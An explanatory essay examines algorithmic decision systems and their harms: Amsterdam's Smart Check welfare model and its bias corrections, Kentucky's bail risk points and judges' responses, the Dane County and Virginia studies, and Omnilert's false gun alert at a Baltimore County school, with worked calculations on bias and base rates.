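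Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group that didn't warrant investigation, which was 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. Because those shares differ, a model can equalise both rows only if it never flags anyone wrongly. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group would satisfy the city's definition, but it would wrongly flag about 28% of the Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. If staff had been too quick to label foreigners' applications as suspicious, part of the difference between 53% and 40% would be an error.

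To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. It gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among cases worth investigating, and did the opposite among the rest. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap on the last measure in the table. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't tried to reduce.

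### The pilot and the caseworkers

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. This time the bias went in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

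The model flagged too many applicants, probably because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't identify a cause.

Chance may account for part of the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, or 120. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged 146 of them. Even if the model wrongly flagged men and women at the same rate in the long run, a gap this large or larger would appear in about one in twelve such pilots.

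The model's weights can't explain why the results changed in the pilot, because the city had already tested the same corrected version. But the applicants were new, and a flag counted as wrongful only if an employee later decided that the application was in order. Even an expert who understood every term in Smart Check would have needed the 2023 applications, and employees' decisions on them, to predict whom it would burden.

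Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which was unusual. They too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing them with the first version of Smart Check would therefore have shifted wrongful flags from women to men and from Dutch to non-Dutch applicants, while the corrected version seems to have left the distribution roughly unchanged. The pilot couldn't compare the model with the caseworkers directly, because the model had taken over their screening.

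The project's managers wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. Amsterdam estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

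Screening went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice, since they were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why we hold AI to a higher standard than people, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

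### What openness settled

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check before the pilot's results were known. It first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 it nevertheless asked the city to end the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that screening all applications with an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applications would be fraudulent.

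Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought that no technical correction could make the system acceptable. He warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. He objected more fundamentally to judging people by data about past behaviour when nobody can predict what they will do.

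Openness arguably worked in both cases. Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in Rotterdam, and an alderman had said there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. Once outsiders had the model, they could show that it was biased and measure by how much. Amsterdam's own figures showed bias, so the city gave up a project it had spent years on. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records with reporters, so it ran their tests itself and sent them the totals. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the outside analysis confirmed the main findings.

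On the other reading, the figures were never an answer to the Participation Council's question. El Aazani and colleagues' assessment of Rotterdam's inputs supports this. They accepted age, which had the largest effect on the scores, and rejected gender and the number of children, which had much smaller effects. They judged each input by whether it was relevant to a welfare check, whether the law protected it and whether it was a proxy for someone's origin. None of these can be determined from the size of an input's effect inside the model. They also rejected the type of model, because an official could explain a decision only by telling people how many of the trees had led to their selection because of their age and how many because of their living arrangements.

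The two readings are compatible. Access to the models revealed who bore the burden, and this was enough to stop Smart Check. If the pilot had shown no bias, the council would still have objected to screening every applicant to catch the few who cheat, and more testing of the model could not have resolved that objection. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model would also make mistakes, but a person it wrongly selected might only receive an unnecessary letter.

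## Bail scores in the hands of different judges

Reporters spent about a year obtaining Rotterdam's model and then had to run experiments to find out how it worked. Kentucky's bail model, by contrast, was a list of twelve yes-or-no questions with points attached. From March 2011 to mid-2013, court staff used it to estimate whether an arrested person would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A judge then decided whether that person could go home without paying bail.

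People who can't afford money bail stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested him in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

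### Adding up the points

The table lists Kentucky's questions in shortened form, with scores for an invented defendant. He has lived in the county for years but has no verified income. Police arrested him while he had another case pending, and he has misdemeanour convictions and once missed a court date.

| Question | Points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than a year in the area | 2 | 0 |
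| No verified means of support | 1 | 1 |
| Charged with a Class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| Charged while another case was pending | 7 | 7 |
| Warrant for missing court, or missed court before in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court before over a criminal traffic violation | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 | 0 |
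| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 12 |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this man is a moderate risk. With a history of drug abuse, he would have 14 points and be a high risk. Court officers told the judge only the level, so a 6 and a 13 were both reported as moderate.

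Anyone can fully explain this man's score by adding up the points by hand. The table doesn't show why a pending case is worth seven points, which is enough by itself to rule out a low-risk rating. Kentucky's officials got the weights by fitting a statistical model to the state's court records. The table also has no instructions for what a judge should do with a moderate risk.

A newer tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), works in much the same way. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, it uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record to produce three scores. Two, for missing court and for any new arrest, run from 1 to 6. The third, for a new violent arrest, becomes a flag that is either present or absent. In *PSA Requirements* (2022), APPR tells courts not to merge the three scores and to show the results for all nine factors in every report.

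The PSA leaves the decision to the judge, but each locality must write a table that matches scores to conditions of release. Two counties can therefore recommend different conditions for people with the same scores, even before any judge departs from a recommendation.

### Kentucky's new recommendation

A Kentucky law that took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. It made no recommendation for people with high scores, and it didn't change the questions or the points. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

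The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of this change in 2018. She found that judges set bail quite differently after the law, but that only slightly more people got out of jail before trial. Bail decisions can change more than releases do because some people pay their bail and go home anyway. Judges also gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased.

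Stevenson studied the law as a whole, which also required judges to consider the risk level, previously optional, and told police to issue citations rather than make arrests for many minor offences. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the points stayed the same, and leaves out the offences affected by the change in policing.

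Among people with low or moderate scores, the rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points more than it did among people with high scores. The high-scoring group had no new recommendation, and its rate hardly changed.

Albright also compared people on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Two other differences also contributed to this gap: judges heard "moderate" for people just below the line and "high" for those just above it, and more of those just above it had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of avoiding money bail among people with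 14 points.

This assumes that judges had always considered the risk levels. Albright estimates that before the law they did so in about 80% of cases. If the risk levels caused the entire earlier gap of 6.5 points, they would have caused a gap of 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points, once every judge had to consider them. That would leave 4.6 points (12.7 − 8.1) as the effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 30%. Albright therefore gives a range of 30% to 40% for people near the line.

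Release without money bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for people charged with misdemeanours who had no points, even though judges hardly needed the score to know that these people were low risk.

### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see the mistake. If the judge sets bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

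P(misconduct if released) × cost of misconduct > P(jail if bail is set) × cost of jailing

where the costs are to the judge's reputation. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of staying in jail if she sets bail. If misconduct would cost her 4 and jailing him would cost her 1, she compares 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and sets bail. If she can say that the legislature recommended his release, misconduct might cost her only 2. The first product then falls to 0.4, and she lets him go, though her estimate of his risk is the same as before.

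The results fit this theory and count against the idea that recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction. But court records don't show judges' motives. Some judges may have deferred to the legislature out of respect for the law, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

Albright cites Hausman's (2024) study of a setting outside the courts, the American immigration agency ICE. Releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

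### Black and White defendants with the same score

An earlier draft of the same paper, Albright (2024), reports that the law opened a racial gap, even though everyone with the same score got the same recommendation. Before the law, about 31% of White defendants and 30% of Black defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

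Most of the racial difference arose because the judges who followed the recommendation less were the ones who saw more Black defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. At most, a small part of it seems to have come from the same judges following the recommendation for White defendants and ignoring it for Black defendants.

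Suppose one judge sees 900 White and 100 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient towards all of them. Another sees 100 of each and becomes 5 points more lenient towards all of them. The average gain for White defendants is (900 × 20 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 18.5 points, and for Black defendants it is (100 × 20 + 100 × 5) / 200 = 12.5 points. Neither judge treats anyone differently by race, but the law helps White defendants more on average.

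In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Albright looked at 114 judges with at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law. For every 10 points higher the Black share of a judge's defendants was, the judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points weaker. Geography mattered in Stevenson's study too, since she found no change in racial disparities once she accounted for different trends in different courts.

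In its summary of a study of judges who resist risk tools, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says such a tool made racial bias in judges' decisions worse in Kentucky. The racial disparity did grow, but "bias in judges' decisions" suggests something about individual judges that Albright's results mostly don't support.

It's less clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected them less from political criticism in racially mixed places, but also considers differences in experience, contested elections and earlier releases that went badly. These results should be treated as provisional, because the 2025 draft doesn't list them among its main findings.

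### What a fixed score can show

All of these judges used the same points table, so the table can't explain why one judge followed the recommendation and another didn't. The comparison resembles the example of the two landlords, but with real people and over a hundred decision-makers. It's also stronger than the evidence from Rotterdam and Amsterdam, where nobody measured how different caseworkers responded to the same welfare score.

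But two defendants with the same score can differ in other ways. The judge also hears about the alleged incident, which might be shoplifting or a knife fight. In Kentucky she usually heard this over the phone from a court officer and decided within minutes, without seeing the defendant. Her information was limited but went beyond the twelve answers. If Black and White defendants with 12 points tended to differ in such details, judges might have been responding to those differences.

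Such differences presumably existed before June 2011 too, when the racial gap was small, so they could explain the new gap only if the law changed how much they mattered. Counties also differ in their crime rates, jails and politics, so a judge's response may reflect the county more than the judge. This distinction matters less for explaining the harm, since both the judge and the county are outside the model, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to retrain judges or build a bigger jail.

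### A randomised trial in Dane County

The Kentucky evidence assumes that nothing else changed in June 2011 that affected defendants with low and high scores differently. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and described it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They believe it was the first real-world trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

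Over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, the researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation. The judge chose between releasing each defendant on their signature and requiring cash bail.

In preliminary data covering about 1,900 cases, showing the judge the scores had little overall effect on the decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The scores had little effect on racial differences.

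A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), tests whether the scores made the decisions more accurate. A perfectly accurate judge would require cash only from people who would otherwise miss court or be arrested again. By this standard, the recommendations didn't improve the judge's decisions, and replacing the judge with the recommendations would have made them worse.

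Without the scores, the judge released 74.8% of people on their signature, including 20.7% for whom the hidden recommendation was cash bail. When the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

This may help explain why a recommendation had a large effect in Kentucky but not in Dane County. Kentucky's judges had let 32% of people go without money bail, and the new law recommended doing so for 90%. If Albright is right about blame, the recommendation offered many of these judges protection from blame for a lenient decision. In Dane County the judge was already more lenient than the tool and had less need for that protection. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two places differ in many other ways.

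The trial's 2020 analysis looked at a single judge, so it can't show how judges differ. The judge also saw the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't separate their effects the way Albright did. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) raises a general problem with such trials, which is that the way researchers assign the scores may itself change how people decide. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may start to guess them in the other half, which would make the scores' effect look smaller than it is. The paper's simulations with the Dane County data vary the judge's decisions but keep the defendants' recorded outcomes fixed, so they can't show who would have been better off.

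### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Judges in Virginia use risk scores in felony sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they were pursuing other aims.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, as in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises their scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy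 because they consider young people less to blame.

A judge who ignores a high score for a nineteen-year-old may still agree that the defendant is likely to reoffend. The score predicts only reoffending, while a sentence is also supposed to reflect how much punishment someone deserves. As with cost in the hospital case, the label differs from what the people using the score care about. In Virginia, though, the judges could correct for the difference, and they did so more readily than the hospital's doctors.

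In a brief comparing the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". The evidence supports this, but it comes from studies that looked for differences in how judges used the same tool. A study that gave the same judges different tools might have found that the tool matters a great deal.

### Testing the points and the cut-off

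The choice of cut-off could be a reason to pay more attention to the table. Kentucky's legislature chose 14, but according to Albright, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. With a cut-off of 4, the invented defendant with 12 points would have had no recommendation in his favour.

The table of questions and the cut-off also contribute to the racial gap. Black defendants in Kentucky averaged 6.4 points and White defendants 5.3, largely because Black defendants were more likely to have missed court or to have felony or violent convictions. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 percentage points.

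Whether that smaller gap is unfair depends on whether the higher scores reflect a higher risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, researchers estimated this for New York City, using a machine-learning algorithm they built without race as an input. It recommended release for White defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a similar disparity. A transparent table can therefore be discriminatory, and reading its points is not enough to detect it. The researchers also had to estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released.

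An easier test is to rescore old cases. Anyone with Kentucky's records could remove the question about drug abuse, count how many people drop below 14 points, and compare the numbers by race. This would show whose recommendation would change, but not who would get out of jail, because that depends on whether judges follow the recommendation.

To find that out, a court could randomly assign each case to one of two tables and have the same judges decide all the cases. It could also randomise whether the judge sees a recommendation or only the risk level. If switching tables changed who went to jail, the table would matter in that court. If switching changed this only when judges saw a recommendation, the table's effect would depend on how the court presented it. None of the studies in Kentucky, Dane County or Virginia did this.

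*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) tries to get part of the answer from the existing Dane County trial data. The PSA is a fixed rule that gives everyone with the same nine answers the same scores, so the trial has no data on how those people would fare with different scores. The method uses stated assumptions to estimate the range of possible outcomes under different scores, and changes the rule only where even the worst case is unlikely to be worse than the result under the present rule. The analysis found that the tool could safely rate some people as lower risk, but the data were uninformative about several of its parts.

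The cut-off would matter most if judges had no say. Kentucky later came close to this with its Administrative Release programme, which releases eligible low-level arrestees automatically. In a separate study, Albright (2025) found that the programme raised release without money bail by 50 percentage points, more than tripling the rate. Hours in detention fell by 43%, and missed court dates rose by 3.3 points. The 2011 recommendation had raised release without money bail by only 15 points, though for a different group of people. Under automatic release, someone just inside the eligibility rule is sure to benefit from it, while someone just outside can't count on a lenient judge for the same benefit, so a badly drawn rule would do more harm than a badly drawn recommendation.

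## The school gun detector in Baltimore County

Kentucky's judges were told a risk level and then decided what to do about it. At a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, trained staff reviewed an AI gun alert, correctly decided that there was no gun, and cancelled the alert. Armed police still arrived seventeen minutes later and handcuffed four teenagers.

The alert came from Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert that searches images from ordinary security cameras for objects resembling firearms. The county's school system started using it in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024. According to The Baltimore Banner, the contract costs $2.6 million over three years and covers about 9,500 cameras.

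### From 7:04 to 7:23

People are supposed to check every alert before anyone calls the police. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that when the software's estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the picture before sending it to the school system. Trained safety staff there either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it, after which nothing more should happen. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

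On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home from football practice. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
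| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

So someone from the police department had helped cancel the alert before others from the department set out. *Omnilert*, a web page about the case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, gives the students' lawyers' account of what happened at 7:17. They allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot from the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to the county police.

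*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts what the students say happened next. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. When they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." According to PC Gamer, officers spotted the Doritos bag in a bin about three minutes after detaining the students. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes how the officers then gathered around the picture from the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a gun. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, later said that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

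### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints about the software, and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The cancellation came as a text message, which was easy to overlook while watching the video on a phone or enlarging the student's hand. The principal had opened the video from a text message and paused it to enlarge the picture. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach safety staff and police had told her the grounds were clear.

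Investigators also heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but they couldn't verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. They found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and that nobody had received individual training. Another weakness was that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

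The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training school executives and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The school system agreed and retrained its administrators. None of these recommendations changes the detector, though the one about the app concerns Omnilert's product. A vendor can contribute to a harm through its scaffold, such as the way it displays a cancellation, even if its model's weights did not contribute to the mistake.

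### Light on the bag or the position of the hand

Omnilert and the inspector general explained the false alert differently. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that lighting and other image problems made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. In a report quoted by the AI Incident Database, Allen recalled "two hands and one finger out". That doesn't sound much like an item held near the hip, so he and the investigators may have been describing different moments.

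Both explanations could be right. According to Matthews's summary of the inspector general's findings, the object's reflective properties, its position and the hand movements all contributed. But nobody appears to have published an examination of the detector's internals. Omnilert declined to release even the image, citing its privacy policy. The police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

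Someone with access to the detector and the original video could test both explanations without studying the weights. They could dull the shine on the bag while leaving the hand alone, then restore the shine and change the angle of the hand. If each change alone brought the estimate below the threshold, the alert had depended on both features. A researcher would have to intervene on the network's activations to find out how it combined them.

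Knowing what the detector reacts to could help the school system anticipate false alerts it hasn't had yet, just as CLIP's neurons explained why a written label could mislead that model. A detector that reacts mainly to shiny objects might also flag a foil-wrapped sandwich, while one that reacts to the way people hold things might flag a phone or an umbrella. Knowing the mechanism would not help anyone anticipate that a principal would miss a text message.

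### Doubts about the finding on race

Allen and his three friends are Black. Some complaints to the inspector general alleged that the software targeted students of colour, but the investigators concluded that it "did not show any bias". According to The Baltimore Banner, they reasoned that the software focuses on a moving object and doesn't consider a person's race or gender.

This is a weak reason, because the hospital algorithm had no input for race and Smart Check had none for nationality, yet both treated groups differently. A camera picture also includes the skin of the hand holding the object. If the hand's position mattered, skin colour might affect how clearly the software can separate the hand from the object. The investigators may be right, but one incident can't show that a detector is unbiased. Filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same way,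 and comparing how often the detector flags them, would test for this. News accounts of the investigation mention no such test.

Davis still believes that racial bias played a part. He told WMAR-2 News that the system would flag a Black person who walked up to the school with a dog but not a white woman who did the same, a claim that is also untested. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white, a question that examining the detector could not answer.

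The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, likewise saw bias in how adults reacted to the alert. It pointed out that Black students make up 39% of the county's students but receive 62% of its suspensions, and that police in the schools arrest them at 2.7 times the rate for white students. These figures make Davis's question reasonable, but they don't show what this principal would have done with a picture of a white student, particularly since she was responding to a message about a possible gun.

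### A better detector or a noticed text message

If the detector hadn't mistaken the bag for a gun, there would have been no alert, and police would have had no reason to come. The principal presumably wouldn't have called anyone if she had noticed the cancellation. The harm required both the false alert and the missed cancellation, so we can't assign a fixed percentage of it to either.

The detector's mistake caused the alert, but only the missed message explains why police came after the reviewers had cancelled it. Every false alert that staff cancel begins with a similar mistake, and hardly any end with students in handcuffs.

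By 7:04 the network had finished the calculation that led to the alert. Nobody cancelled the alert until at least a minute later, and the principal made her report at 7:17. The activations behind the alert therefore couldn't have reflected either event, and they would have been the same if the principal had read the text message in time.

A better detector would still have made such an evening less likely. Suppose the staff cancel 2,000 false alerts, each with a one in 1,000 chance that somebody overlooks the cancellation and calls the police. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Halving the number of false alerts with a better detector, or halving the chance that somebody overlooks a cancellation, would reduce it to about 63%. The real numbers are unknown, but the school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, so even a rare oversight was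 likely to happen eventually.

Other people could also have prevented the harm. Omnilert's monitoring staff had seen the picture and forwarded it. The precinct could have asked whether the alert was still active. The students' lawyers now recommend that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. With those changes, the dispatcher would probably not have sent officers, even after the principal's mistake.

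The school system and Omnilert both defended the technology. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. On its website, the company quotes the inspector general, Richard Henry, as saying in a radio interview, "We found that this system works 100% of the time."

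These statements are hard to reconcile with a false alarm unless "works" means only that the software sends people pictures that might show a gun. By that standard, no number of false alarms would count against the software. It's fair to say the designers expected some false alarms and relied on people to catch them. If so, the system they designed includes those people and the messages they receive, and that larger system failed on October 20.

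### The lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), they accuse school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They also accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of unlawful searches. In a press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), their lawyers say the AI's error started "a chain of human failures".

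Besides damages, the students want a court order barring the county from using Gun Detect, or anything comparable, until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Under that order, the county could resume using the same detector once it improved its procedures, but could not switch to a competitor's before then. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

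### Why most alarms in a school are false

Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both figures apply to the same alerts, then for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 alerts reached the school system and fewer than four required notifying the police.

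The students allege that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, which is a stronger claim than the inspector general's figures support. Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert says the alerts its reviewers dismissed included some involving police officers, student cadets, props for plays and a game called Senior Assassin. A police officer's pistol is a real gun, so flagging it is correct but of no use to the school.

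Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms where guns are rare. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of visible guns that it flags, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of sightings without a gun that it flags anyway. A sighting here is one person passing one camera. If a fraction p of sightings involves a gun, the share of alerts that are real is

P(gun | alert) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

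The table shows what a hypothetical detector would do with ten million sightings in three places. Its sensitivity is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

| Sightings that involve a gun | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

The detector has the same weights in all three rows and is equally good at telling guns from other things. A head teacher in the first place would learn that alerts are nearly always wrong, while a guard in the last would learn to trust them. A researcher who understood the whole network could perhaps estimate s and f for a given kind of picture, but would need information about the place to estimate p.

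The detector matters too. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.001% would reduce the false alerts from 10,000 to 100, and about half of all alerts would then be real. Its error rates depend partly on the setting, because poor light or a badly placed camera can make the same detector miss more guns or flag more harmless objects.

The rarity of guns also affects how to read the estimate in the Kenwood alert. The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Suppose a detector was trained on pictures, half of which showed guns, and its estimates were accurate for that mix. An estimate of 90% then means that such a picture is nine times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't. If only one sighting in 100,000 at a school involves a gun, the probability that this one does is about one in 11,000. Nobody outside Omnilert seems to know how the company arrived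 at its figure, so this calculation may not apply to it, and a principal who reads "90%" on her phone can't tell whether it does.

### A missed gun in Nashville

The same product allegedly missed a real gun nine months earlier. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. Matthews reports that a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, along with the company that installed and maintained the system. The student alleges that the detector was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. The student also accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how much the system depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. Nobody has yet established these claims in court.

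The recorded video could show where to look for the cause. If the gun never appeared in the video, no image detector could have found it, and the explanation lies in where the cameras were or how the gunman carried the weapon. If the gun was plainly visible, there is good reason to examine the network.

Omnilert could catch more guns by lowering the threshold for an alert, but this would also cause more false alarms. For example, the change might raise the invented detector's sensitivity from 95% to 98% and its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If one sighting in 100,000 involves a gun, the detector would then catch three more guns in ten million sightings and raise 20,000 more false alarms. Many schools would accept the extra alarms if reviewers canceled each one within two minutes and nobody acted on it afterwards. But if one in 1,000 still brought armed police, they would respond to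 20 more false alarms, as they did at Kenwood.

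## Evidence across many systems

Researchers know the cases discussed so far in unusual detail because someone obtained a model file, court records or a company's own account, and such cases may not be typical. Incident collections give less detail about each case but cover many more systems, so they might show whether harms usually come from models or from the settings where people use them.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

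*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The researchers took 1,143 incidents from a monitor run by the OECD and the rest from two smaller public databases. They assigned each incident one primary failure, which they defined as the mechanism most directly involved in the harm.

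| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or contextual | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of a setting (398), breaking regulations (227), encouraging over-reliance or seeming misleadingly human (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliability (128), invented facts (47) |
| Privacy and data | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

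Jiao and colleagues give My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023, as one example of a violated norm. It discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical rather than merely model-internal", and argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in a school that hasn't configured it for children.

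### Why the model's share isn't 15%

The Kenwood alert, which is in the collection, illustrates one problem with reading the table as showing that models cause 15% of the harm. Jiao and colleagues count it as a model failure because the detector mistook a bag for a gun, but they also attribute its severity to the school's escalation procedure and list the lack of human confirmation as a contributing failure. But three people had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, and police came because the principal missed the cancellation. The researchers' rule is to choose the most direct mechanism, so the incident arguably belongs in the first row.

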